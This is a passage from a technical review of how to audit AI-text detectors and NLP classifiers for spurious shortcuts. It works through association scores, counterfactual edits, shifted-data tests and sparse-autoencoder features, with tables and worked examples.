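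The experiments are less reliable than the neat formula makes them seem. AI tools ran most of them, the researchers did not review the code in detail, and they estimate about an 80% chance that their overall account is right. Real corpora also contain many imperfect cues, and strengths measured on pairs of features carried over poorly when the researchers correlated six features at once.

### UNMASK: testing the same features for association and reliance

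Ravuru and Srivastava provide the most direct evidence on whether association predicts reliance, because their UNMASK procedure measures both for the same features. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

GPT-4o read 5,000 unlabelled examples in batches of 40 and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a line of code that returns true or false. This produced 625 candidates. Qwen3-32B checked whether each line of code matched the description of its pattern, and GPT-4o rewrote any code that failed. Dropping faulty patterns and merging near-duplicates left 172.

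They then tested the patterns with Fisher's exact test, using Benjamini-Hochberg control at 5%, and retested them on the held-out 30% of examples. They kept only patterns with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both tests. From these they chose ten, giving equal weight to the log odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern, and the share of examples containing the pattern that have the label.

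Before making any edits, they screened the features using texts in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. In the invented corpus of peer reviews, these would be the 100 human reviews that contain "thorough". Suppose the detector wrongly flags eight of them, and 27 of the 900 human reviews without the word. A test for the difference between 8% and 3% gives

z = (0.08 − 0.03) / √[0.035 × 0.965 × (1/100 + 1/900)] = 2.58

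where 0.035 is the rate for both groups together. The one-sided p-value is 0.005, so "thorough" would pass at the 1% level that they used. The screen needs no rewriting, but reviewers who write "thorough" may also share other habits that trigger the detector. It also did nothing to narrow the list in their experiments, since all ten features passed for both models.

Finally, they measured the paired shifts from GPT-4o's edits and counted a feature as used if the mean drop was more than 3 points with p below 0.01. They trained each model three times and got the same verdicts.

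| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples | Mean shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% token overlap | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
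| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "no" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
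| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa six, so a strong association was a fairly good sign of reliance. But features with larger odds ratios did not tend to produce larger shifts (rank correlation −0.30 across the ten features). The size of the shift was more closely related to the share of examples containing the feature (0.72). This makes sense because a feature that occurs in more texts can reduce the average training loss more. It is also a reason to prefer scores that take frequency into account, such as chi-square, over the odds ratio alone.

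However, ten features is a small sample, and they had already been selected for strong association. Three of them are versions of word overlap, and removing overlap means rewriting much of the sentence, which may itself produce a larger shift.

The feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, counted as used by neither model, but the evidence for this is weaker than that result suggests. The feature's mean shift was larger than those of two features that counted as used by BERT, but it had only 27 pairs. With 27 pairs, the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size was 34% at the 5% significance level, and lower at the 1% level that Ravuru and Srivastava required. About 70 pairs would have made an effect of the same size significant. They acknowledge the low power but still think that the models probably don't use the feature.

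The three features that only BERT used are better examples of association without reliance. Both models were tested on the same edits, and RoBERTa's average shift stayed below 3 points for each feature. Even so, conclusions about reliance depend on which examples a rule selects. RoBERTa relied on negation in general, but not on "no" or "none" after a premise with "there" or "is", even though all of those examples contain a negation.

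A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how much a model relies on a feature. The edits showed that both BERT and RoBERTa used word overlap. HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, includes sentence pairs such as "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer", which share all their words although neither implies the other. On non-entailment pairs of this kind, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%.

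### Why no sentiment word counted as used

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on short sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on full reviews (IMDB). Most of the features it selected were sentiment words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with mean odds ratios of 4.94 on SST-2 and 5.14 on IMDB. Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test with edits. None counted as used by BERT, and the mean shifts were only −0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

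They consider this the correct result because sentiment words express what the label measures. That is a reason to call the words legitimate, but the edit test is supposed to show whether the model uses them. Elsewhere they write that the models have learned to ignore these associations, which is hard to believe of a classifier that gets 92% of IMDB reviews right.

The edits are a more likely explanation. The editing prompt template told GPT-4o to preserve the label and not to replace the word with a synonym. To remove "terrible" from "a terrible film", it would have to express the same dislike in another way, perhaps as "a film I regret paying for". The classifier would then have new evidence for the old label, so its prediction would hardly change. An IMDB review can also contain many other negative remarks, and if the predicted probability is already close to 1, losing one makes little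 difference. The result shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words when the rest of the text conveys the same opinion.

Two of their other results support this reading. Using LEACE to erase these features from the model's internal representation reduced accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%. LEACE is a much blunter intervention than editing a word, but the drop suggests that the model does use the sentiment information. In the toxicity data, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults express toxicity about as directly as "terrible" expresses dislike, and "stupid" was on the IMDB list too, so whether a word is legitimate evidence can't explain why one test found a huge effect and the other almost none.

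A better test for sentiment would add a word without changing the reviewer's opinion, for example by inserting "my neighbour had called it excellent" into a hostile review. Audits of AI-text detectors could also miss a detector's reliance on a word. If the editor has to remove "thorough" while keeping the review typical of AI writing, it may add another stock phrase, and the detector will appear not to rely on "thorough".

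### Comparing UNMASK with a PMI ranking

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not and annotated for mentions of eight identity groups. A classifier trained on it can learn to treat a mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named an identity group. The ten UNMASK features included terms for every group except "male" and "female".

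The two lists are not quite comparable. A PMI entry is a single word, while one UNMASK rule can cover a group of related words, such as racial and ethnic identifiers. An auditor would also read more than ten lines of a PMI ranking. Still, PMI ranked legitimate evidence of toxicity at the top and the more worrying features further down.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used each list to retrain BERT. Their main method was Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* describes retraining that layer on data in which the spurious correlation does not hold. Ravuru and Srivastava built such data by selecting equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without each feature. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of the eight groups and reported the lowest of the 16 accuracies.

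| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% | 1.3 | 92.6% |
| PMI | 64.8% | 6.9 | 90.4% |
| Language model proposals without validation | 65.1% | 4.2 | 89.7% |
| PMI with statistical validation | 68.2% | 0.9 | 90.5% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 1.9 | 91.0% |

The validation step appears to help even an ordinary PMI list, mostly by making the results more consistent. The benefit of testing for reliance is less clear. The 71.8% comes from the nine features that passed a stricter test, in which the editor removed one feature and kept the others. With all ten features, the figure was 70.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs, and for RoBERTa the full list did slightly better.

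The ranking reversed with another retraining method, product of experts. This method trains a simple model on the suspect features alone and combines it with the main model, so that the main model gains less from learning them. PMI then reached 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. For each of the eight groups, UNMASK gave higher accuracy than the average of the three simpler lists on non-toxic comments and lower accuracy on toxic ones. Averaged over these 16 figures, the methods were within 0.6 points of one another. A retraining score therefore depends on the retraining method and on which errors matter more, and it can't show which list better describes what the original model used.

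By default, GPT-4o removed all the suspect features in a comment together, so the toxicity shifts are at best upper limits on each feature's effect. For example, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 49.4 points, but part of that drop may come from removing an insult in the same comment.

UNMASK also can't find a shortcut that no simple rule expresses, such as a difference in topic or overall style. BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test AI-text detectors or prompt-attack detectors. They did run the discovery stage on a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part of that dataset, rejection was associated with more than three bullet points (odds ratio 6.11) and with the phrase "In summary," (4.94). An audit of an AI-text corpus would look for similar patterns and could be cheap, since a full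 run on MultiNLI cost under $10 in model fees.

### Edits that change the label instead of the feature

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, combines an association ranking with generated edits. He ranks the 2-grams in SNLI hypotheses by a version of LMI that uses the logarithm of the count, so that very common phrases matter less. Ordinary LMI ranked "in the" highest for contradiction, although only 42% of its occurrences had that label. His version ranked "nobody is" highest, and 100% of its occurrences were labeled contradiction.

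A language model then edits the premise so that the correct label changes, but leaves the hypothesis, which contains the suspect 2-gram, unchanged. For example, with the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moves two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Two other model calls must approve each edit. A classifier that looks only at the hypothesis gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both the original and the edited example right.

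ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, labelled 89.4% of ordinary SNLI examples correctly and 81.6% of the examples in these pairs, but it got both members right in only 63.5% of pairs. The last two figures imply that it got both wrong in about 0.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% if its errors were independent. So in nearly every failed pair, exactly one answer was correct. We would expect this pattern from a model that repeats its answer because of the hypothesis, but an edited premise with the wrong label would have the same effect.

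The experiment doesn't show which 2-grams the model relies on, because it never removes them. It also doesn't test hypotheses without a suspect 2-gram for comparison, so some of the failures may come from a general difficulty with edited premises. After further training on such pairs, mixed with ordinary examples, the model got both examples right in 81.0% of pairs, and it got 88.4% of ordinary examples right. The training improved results on this kind of pair, but the improvement doesn't identify what caused the original errors.

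### What each method needs and misses

An auditor can use association scores and attribution to choose which features to edit. Neither method finds every relevant feature, so the auditor should also include features suggested by how the corpus was made.

| | Association scores | Attribution scores | Counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Labelled texts, but no model | The trained detector and, for some methods, access to its internals | The detector's outputs, a suspected feature and checked edits |
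| Question answered | Does the feature go with the label in this data? | Which parts of this text get credit for this prediction? | Does the prediction change when this feature changes? |
| What it can miss | Features that matter only in combination, or that the model learned in pretraining | Redundant features, and features such as length that belong to no single word | Features nobody suspected, rare features, and features that other signs in the text can replace |
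| What can cause a false alarm | A feature that the tokenizer discards or that other features make redundant | Unnatural altered copies or a poorly chosen baseline | An edit that also changes grammar, length, other features or the correct label |
| Main cost | Judging where each association comes from | From one to thousands of detector runs per text | Writing and checking the edits |

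## Testing AI-text detectors on other prompts, models and sources

Counterfactual edits can only test features that an auditor already suspects. Testing a detector on shifted data (texts from a different source, topic, prompt or generating model than the training data) can expose a problem that nobody suspected. If the detector relies on a feature that correlates with the label only in the training corpus, it should make more mistakes on texts where that correlation is absent.

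Suppose 95% of the AI reviews in a corpus have bold headers, because the prompt asked for them, and 5% of the human reviews do. A detector that flags every review with a header is right 95% of the time. Its accuracy is also about 95% on a random tenth of the corpus held out for testing, because headers are about as common in each class there. A larger random test set would only estimate the same number more precisely. But if another prompt produces headers in only 10% of AI reviews, the detector catches 10% of those and still clears 95% of the human ones, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each falls to 52.5%.

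### Holding out one source at a time

In a leave-one-out design, the auditor groups the texts by topic, trains on all topics but one, tests on the remaining one and repeats this for each topic. The same procedure works for prompts, generating models and whole datasets. *MAGE* (2023) is an early example, with ten datasets and 27 language models from seven families. It reports average recall, which is the mean of the share of human texts and the share of AI texts that a detector labels correctly. The best detector, based on the language model Longformer, scored 90.5% when trained on every source, 86.6% on unseen model families and 68.4% on unseen datasets.

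The auditor can also train the detector on a single source and test it on each of the others. This is a harder test because the detector trains on only one kind of text, but the grid of scores shows which sources transfer to which. *M4* (2023) used this design and found that RoBERTa did slightly better than ELECTRA, a similar model, on the training domain but much worse on other domains. Reddit was the best domain to train on. *C-ReD* (2026) reports equally uneven transfer between five domains of Chinese text, with question-and-answer data often a better training source than film reviews.

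Both designs require retraining. For a commercial detector, the auditor can only collect texts from several sources and compare the error rates.

A detector can also pass such a test while relying on a spurious feature, because holding out a source only reveals reliance on features whose correlation with the label differs between sources. For example, if all the AI texts in a dataset came from an API that returns no line breaks, a detector that relies on line breaks will do well on every held-out topic.

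### Six prompts, seven language models and four domains

Changing the dataset usually changes the topic, prompt and generating model together. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) varied them separately in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They collected 12,000 human texts, divided equally between scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models then wrote a counterpart to each text with each of six prompting strategies. One prompt gave little more than a title and a length, another added three human examples, and a third asked the model to imitate the style of one example. Two asked the model to work step by step, and the last had it criticise and revise its own draft.

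The researchers fine-tuned one RoBERTa detector and one DeBERTa detector for every combination of prompt, language model and domain, for a total of 168 each. To test the effect of a new prompt, they kept the language model and domain the same. To test a new language model or domain, they used only the simplest prompt.

Detectors were nearly perfect when tested on text from the same prompt, model and source they were trained on. Accuracy fell to 80–89% when moving between the prompt with three human examples and the other prompts, but switching among the other prompts had little effect. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Changing the source reduced accuracy the most, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

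Xia and colleagues had removed many obvious artefacts from the AI texts, including bullet points, asterisks and openings such as "Certainly!", so these can't explain the drops. However, they describe normalising punctuation only for the human texts, and cleaning the two classes differently can create a new artefact.

### Correlating accuracy with changes in 80 features

To explain the drops, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of past-tense verbs and the number of short sentences. For each feature f and dataset D, they computed the gap between the classes, and then how much this gap changed from training to testing:

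gap(D) = average f in human texts − average f in AI texts

Δ = gap(training data) − gap(test data)

They then correlated Δ with accuracy across all pairs of training and test conditions, ignoring the sign of the correlation. The table gives the strongest correlation for each kind of change and the number of features that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

| What changed | DeBERTa detectors | RoBERTa detectors | Features still significant (DeBERTa, RoBERTa) |
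|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.11 (passive voice) | 0.12 (present tense) | 2, 3 |
| Language model | 0.42 (past tense) | 0.39 ("it") | 15, 28 |
| Domain | 0.30 (passive voice) | 0.29 (passive voice) | 0, 0 |

The highest of these correlations accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy (0.42 squared), and the correlations for prompts account for about 1%. Some individual settings had much stronger correlations. For product reviews written by Llama, accuracy across prompts had a correlation above 0.7 with the change in the number of short sentences. That setting has only 36 pairs of prompts. If we treat the features and the pairs as independent, the best of 80 unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of about 0.43 by chance, so the observed correlation is probably not due to chance alone.

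The formula can miss an important feature because Δ has a sign. Suppose the gap in passive voice is 3 points larger for prompt A than for prompt B. Then Δ is 3 for a detector trained on A and tested on B, and −3 for the reverse. If accuracy drops from 99% to 80% in both directions, the correlation is zero, even if the change in passive voice caused the whole drop. The method mainly detects features that make transfer worse in one direction than in the other. Using the absolute value of Δ would avoid this problem.

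A high correlation doesn't identify the cause either, since many features change together. Xia and colleagues suggest that abstracts are a poor training source because they contain many passive constructions. But there are only four domains, so anything else that distinguishes abstracts from the other three, including their subject matter, would also correlate with poor transfer. No single feature was significant for domains after correction, and they conclude that broader differences are probably the cause. They add that establishing a cause would require controlled interventions or counterfactual examples. The correlations are most useful for choosing what to edit. For the Llama reviews, an auditor could split or join sentences, keeping the other words the same, and check whether the predictions change.

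### Detectors that learn the style of one prompt

Many training corpora contain AI texts from only one or two prompts per task. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that detectors trained on such data learn the style those prompts happen to produce. They studied a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3, a corpus of answers by people and ChatGPT. About 80% of HC3 comes from ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations.

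They trained this detector further on answers to 2,000 new ELI5 questions. Each question had one human answer and two from ChatGPT, one from a plain prompt and one from a prompt with added style instructions. The table shows the detector's AUROC on texts that an older version of ChatGPT wrote from plain prompts, before and after this training.

| Test texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 answers | 93.3 | 100.0 |
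| News articles | 80.7 | 98.1 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 96.1 | 99.0 |

The improvement on news and Wikipedia suggests that the detector learned something beyond ELI5. But any extra training might have helped, even without the second prompt, so Park and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. The next table shows the average probability of "human" that each detector assigned to AI texts, so lower is better.

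| Further training | Plain prompt | Prompt with style instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 28.4% |
| Human texts and plain-prompt texts | 1.7% | 26.1% |
| Human texts and style-instruction texts | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Human texts and both kinds of AI text | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on more plain-prompt texts nearly eliminated the errors on that prompt but barely helped with the other, as expected if the detector learns one prompt's style. A detector trained on AI text from both prompts did well on both. The pattern was the same with a newer version of ChatGPT, although the plain-prompt detector did better on the other prompt (8.7%) than it had with the older version.

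One result fits less neatly, because the detector trained only on style-instruction texts still gave them a 10% probability of being human, five times as much as the detector trained on both kinds. The table also covers only AI texts, so a detector that labelled everything as AI would get perfect scores. The AUROC figures rule this out for the detector trained on both kinds but not for the other two. All the AI texts come from 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

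### A benchmark F1 of 0.97

Pudasaini and colleagues tested transfer between PAN CLEF, whose human texts are largely fiction, and the more varied COLING corpus. They trained four standard classifiers on 30 linguistic features and scored them by F1 for the AI label. With TP for the AI texts that a detector flags, FP for the human texts it flags and FN for the AI texts it misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

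The best classifier scored 0.9734 on PAN CLEF and ranked second on the benchmark's leaderboard. The table gives the range over the four classifiers. The last row is calculated from the share of AI texts in each test set, about 64% and 63%.

| | Tested on PAN CLEF | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PAN CLEF | 0.95–0.97 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Trained on COLING | 0.78–0.83 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Labelling every text as AI | 0.78 | 0.77 |

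The classifiers trained on PAN CLEF did no better on COLING than labelling every text as AI. The classifiers trained on COLING also scored close to that baseline on PAN CLEF, so their scores are weak evidence of transfer. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that these classifiers may transfer better because COLING is more diverse.

Their error analysis covers the best COLING classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The results on 10,000 COLING texts show that an F1 near 0.8 can leave out a lot about a classifier's errors.

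| | Flagged as AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 6,141 | 139 | 6,280 |
| Human texts | 2,753 | 967 | 3,720 |

The classifier labeled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts as AI, a false positive rate of 74%, even though it was tested on the corpus it was trained on. It missed only 2% of the AI texts. F1 for the AI label is still 0.81 because it is calculated without the 967 human texts that the classifier got right. Macro-F1, COLING's official measure, gives the human label equal weight and is only 0.61.

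Paragraph count appears to explain many of the false positives. The human texts that the classifier correctly cleared had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the ones it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the AI texts it caught. SHAP also ranked paragraph count as the most important feature. The feature counts every non-empty line as a paragraph, so hard line breaks can turn a one-paragraph abstract into many "paragraphs". Pudasaini and colleagues call this a formatting artefact but did not edit the texts to confirm it. An easy test would be to join the lines of the correctly cleared human texts and rerun the classifier.

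The wrongly flagged texts also tended to be shorter, with a median of 171 words compared with 212. The second most important feature, how well a text compresses, partly measures length too, because short texts contain less repetition to compress. The threshold probably also contributes to the false flags. The detector misses 2% of AI texts and flags 74% of human ones, so a different threshold could flag fewer human texts while missing more AI texts.

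On PAN CLEF, SHAP ranked the features differently, with the diversity of parts of speech at the top. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns specific to each corpus, but part of the drop may have a simpler cause. They define this diversity as the entropy of the part-of-speech tags, and its average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN CLEF but 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different tags, and English tag sets have only a few dozen, so the feature was probably computed differently for the two corpora. A classifier trained on values near 2 would then be given values near 12, which could disrupt its predictions even if the writing were identical.

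They also tested the best classifier from each corpus on AI texts from three newer models. The table shows the share of these texts that each classifier missed.

| Generating model | Trained on PAN CLEF | Trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The two classifiers fail on different models, which suggests that they learned different cues. But this test contains no human texts, so it doesn't measure false positives. The classifier that flags most human texts as AI would miss few AI texts even if it couldn't tell the two apart, so its 3.4% miss rate for GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of accuracy.

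A final experiment tested the PAN CLEF classifiers on a third corpus, Ghostbuster. The best single classifier had an average F1 of 0.64, but combining all four, which had been trained on the same corpus and features, raised it to 0.95. The features therefore still carried useful information about authorship on the new corpus, and much of the failure came from how a single classifier used them.

### Why accuracy can fall without a spurious feature

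A drop in accuracy only shows that something about the new texts affects the detector. A common cause is that the old threshold no longer suits them, as *MAGE* shows in its detailed results for the Longformer detector.

| Test texts | Human texts correct | AI texts correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar datasets | 82.8% | 98.3% | 99 |
| Unseen datasets | 38.1% | 98.8% | 93 |
| Unseen datasets, new threshold | 82.9% | 80.5% | 93 |

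The detector wrongly flagged most human texts from unseen datasets as AI-written, but still usually scored AI texts higher than human ones. Choosing a new threshold using 0.1% of the data from those datasets raised the average recall from 68.4% to about 82%.

The scores may still have shifted because of a spurious feature. The wrongly flagged human texts were unusually predictable to a language model, and some kinds of writing, such as very short stories, are more predictable than others, whether a person or an AI writes them. If the detector treats predictability as a sign of AI, it will give higher scores to all texts of these kinds. A new threshold corrects the error rates, but the detector would still rely on predictability.

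A detector may also do worse on new texts because they are harder to classify. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 general-purpose language models could tell human texts from machine-written ones. Every test used the same 1,000 human texts, so only the AI texts changed. The average F1 was 74.0% for texts by Llama 3.3 70B and 64.1% for texts by Claude Opus 4.7. The study did not train the models on a detection corpus, so a shortcut learned from one can't explain this difference. Difficulty also depends on the detector, since Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.2% across all the generating models.

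The auditor can check whether the new texts are harder to classify by running a second detector on the same test. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, trained detectors on legal texts, tweets and Wikipedia articles and tested them on news and reviews. In English, a fine-tuned language model reached a macro-F1 of 0.564, while a small network that used only the predictability of each token reached 0.887, so the news and reviews were not too hard to classify. Adding the fine-tuned model to the small network lowered its score to 0.810, so what the fine-tuned model had learned made classification worse. Thresholds may again explain some of these differences.

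Changing the proportion of AI-written texts in the test set can lower a detector's score even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 98% of AI texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. Its F1 is 0.94 if half the texts are AI-written and 0.68 if only a tenth are. The auditor should use the same proportion in both tests or report the two error rates separately. AUROC is also unaffected by the proportion, and comparing it with accuracy at the old threshold helps to show whether the detector only needs a new threshold or has become worse at telling AI text from human text.

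### Linking the drop to a feature

Once these checks are done, the auditor can test how much of the remaining drop a suspected feature explains. A useful first step is to see how much one would expect from the change in its frequency. Suppose that at a familiar conference, 5% of human reviews have bold headers, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its false positive rate there is about 2%. At a new conference, the review form supplies headers, and 60% of human reviews have them. If the detector treated both kinds of review as before, the rate would be

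0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 1% = 12.4%

If the actual rate is 22%, headers either have a larger effect at the new conference or are only part of the explanation. The 12.4% could also be wrong if reviewers who use headers share other habits that trigger the detector.

Editing the reviews can show whether the headers cause the extra false positives. The auditor uses a program to remove the headers from the new conference's human reviews, then runs the detector again. As a placebo, the auditor also makes a similar formatting change that leaves the headers in place. Suppose the detector flags 7% of the reviews without headers and 21% of the placebo versions. The headers then account for 14 of the 20 points by which the false positive rate rose, and the other 6 need another explanation. Adding headers to human reviews from the familiar conference should also raise the rate there. If it doesn't, the headers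 probably matter only in combination with something else about the new reviews.

Data in which the feature points to the opposite label from the one it indicated in training are particularly useful. A detector that relies heavily on the feature should make confident errors in a predictable direction on such data, whereas texts that are simply harder would bring it closer to guessing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used IDMGSP for this purpose because line breaks are more common in its machine texts than in its human texts.

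An auditor who can retrain the detector can also remove the headers from the whole training corpus, retrain, and repeat the test on the new conference. If accuracy improves, that is good evidence that the headers caused part of the drop. If it doesn't, the headers may still have mattered to the original detector, because the retrained one can learn another shortcut.

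## Reading features from inside the detector

Testing on shifted data can show that a detector has a problem without showing which feature causes it. An auditor who has the detector itself, rather than just its outputs, can search its activations for features that might be responsible.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of activations for every token, and each position in the list is a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It does so by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons.

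Suppose a network has only two neurons. The word "thorough" moves their activations toward (1, 0), a double colon toward (0, 1), and an "I" at the start of a sentence toward (−0.6, −0.8). The first neuron reacts to both "thorough" and the initial "I", and the second to the double colon and the initial "I", so reading the neurons one at a time would not separate the three features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that looks for such directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list h, with one entry per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

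h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The function σ typically replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

The first term measures what the reconstruction loses. The second penalises active features, so that only a few fire on any one token. In the two-neuron network, an encoder that uses the three directions turns the activations (2, 0) into 2 for "thorough", 0 for the double colon and −1.2 for "I", which σ replaces with zero. The decoder then rebuilds (2, 0) exactly.

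A higher penalty λ makes the list of active features shorter and easier to read, but omits weak ones. If a feature is present alone with strength a, the value of h that minimises the sum is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ at 0.4, "thorough" would get 1.8 instead of 2, and a feature with a strength of 0.1 would get zero.

### Describing a feature and scoring the description

An autoencoder's features have numbers but no names. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues have a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describe each feature in at most 20 words. They record the feature's highest activation in each training text and sort the texts into bins from weakest to strongest, with a separate bin for texts where the feature never fires. Gemini gets ten texts from across the bins, cropped to about 20 tokens on either side of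 the strongest activation, with the active tokens marked.

To score the description, Gemini gets 50 other snippets and has to predict each one's bin from the description alone. The score is the rank correlation between the true and predicted bins. For n snippets without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a snippet's true and predicted rank. If Gemini puts five snippets in the right order except for swapping two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and the score is 0.9.

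A description can score well even if it is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "thorough" only when "evaluation" follows, but Gemini describes it as "the word thorough". In snippets where the feature doesn't fire, the marked token is a random one, such as "of", so Gemini can easily predict that the feature doesn't fire. A marked "thorough" without "evaluation" after it would expose the error, but the test will rarely include one.

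Dugan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the feature's activity. About half the patterns matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where an overly broad feature description matters. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another feature identified Italian topics almost perfectly, but its automatic description referred to names of researchers.

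### A classifier built from described features

Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to detect AI text in the COLING corpus. They trained autoencoders on its activations at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer, starting from autoencoders that Google had already published for the untuned model. For each text they kept the highest activation of every feature and discarded features whose description scored 0.7 or less. The rest went into a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero:

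log-odds of AI = b + Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

Each feature adds its weight times its activation to the log-odds that a text is AI-written, so an auditor can list each contribution next to the feature's description. In one review written by Llama, the contributions toward AI add up to 3.71 and those toward human add up to −0.43. Adding the constant b, which is −0.37, gives log-odds of 2.91, or a 95% probability that the review is AI-written.

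They also built the same classifier from the features of the untuned Gemma 2. One version used the published autoencoders unchanged, and another used the same autoencoders after further training on COLING texts. The table shows AUROC, and its last three columns are for test sets from other sources.

| Classifier | Same sources as training | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
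| Fine-tuned detector | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Features of the fine-tuned detector | 99.2 | 91.1 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Features of the untuned model, published autoencoders | 95.2 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Features of the untuned model, adapted autoencoders | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Over 930 countable style features | 81.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

On familiar sources, the features of the fine-tuned detector nearly match the detector itself. On the other three sets, the features of the untuned model with adapted autoencoders outperform both. The difference is largest on the COLING test set, where these features catch 89% of AI texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, compared with 53% for the fine-tuned detector.

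Dugan and colleagues suggest that the language model learned to distinguish AI text during pretraining. If so, fine-tuning may have replaced some of the general features it had learned with ones specific to the corpus. It is unclear whether the autoencoders were responsible for the result, because the comparison includes no ordinary linear classifier trained directly on the untuned model's activations. The test sets also share some domains with the training data, including arXiv abstracts and Wikipedia.

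Better reconstruction did not mean better generalisation. The autoencoders for the fine-tuned detectors failed to reproduce 1–5% of the variance in the activations, while the adapted autoencoders for the untuned model missed 7–15%. All these results come from one base model, so they may not hold for detectors built on others. Training the autoencoders took 185 GPU hours. Applying the method to a commercial detector also requires access to its weights.

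### Auditing detectors of AI-written peer reviews

Dugan and colleagues repeated the procedure on a benchmark of 106,413 human reviews for NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, with counterparts written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Every classifier they trained, even the one based on countable style features, distinguished human from generated reviews almost perfectly on held-out data. They took this as a sign of artefacts in the data. They had already inserted the names of the review form's sections as bold headers in both classes, so that a classifier couldn't separate the classes by the headers alone.

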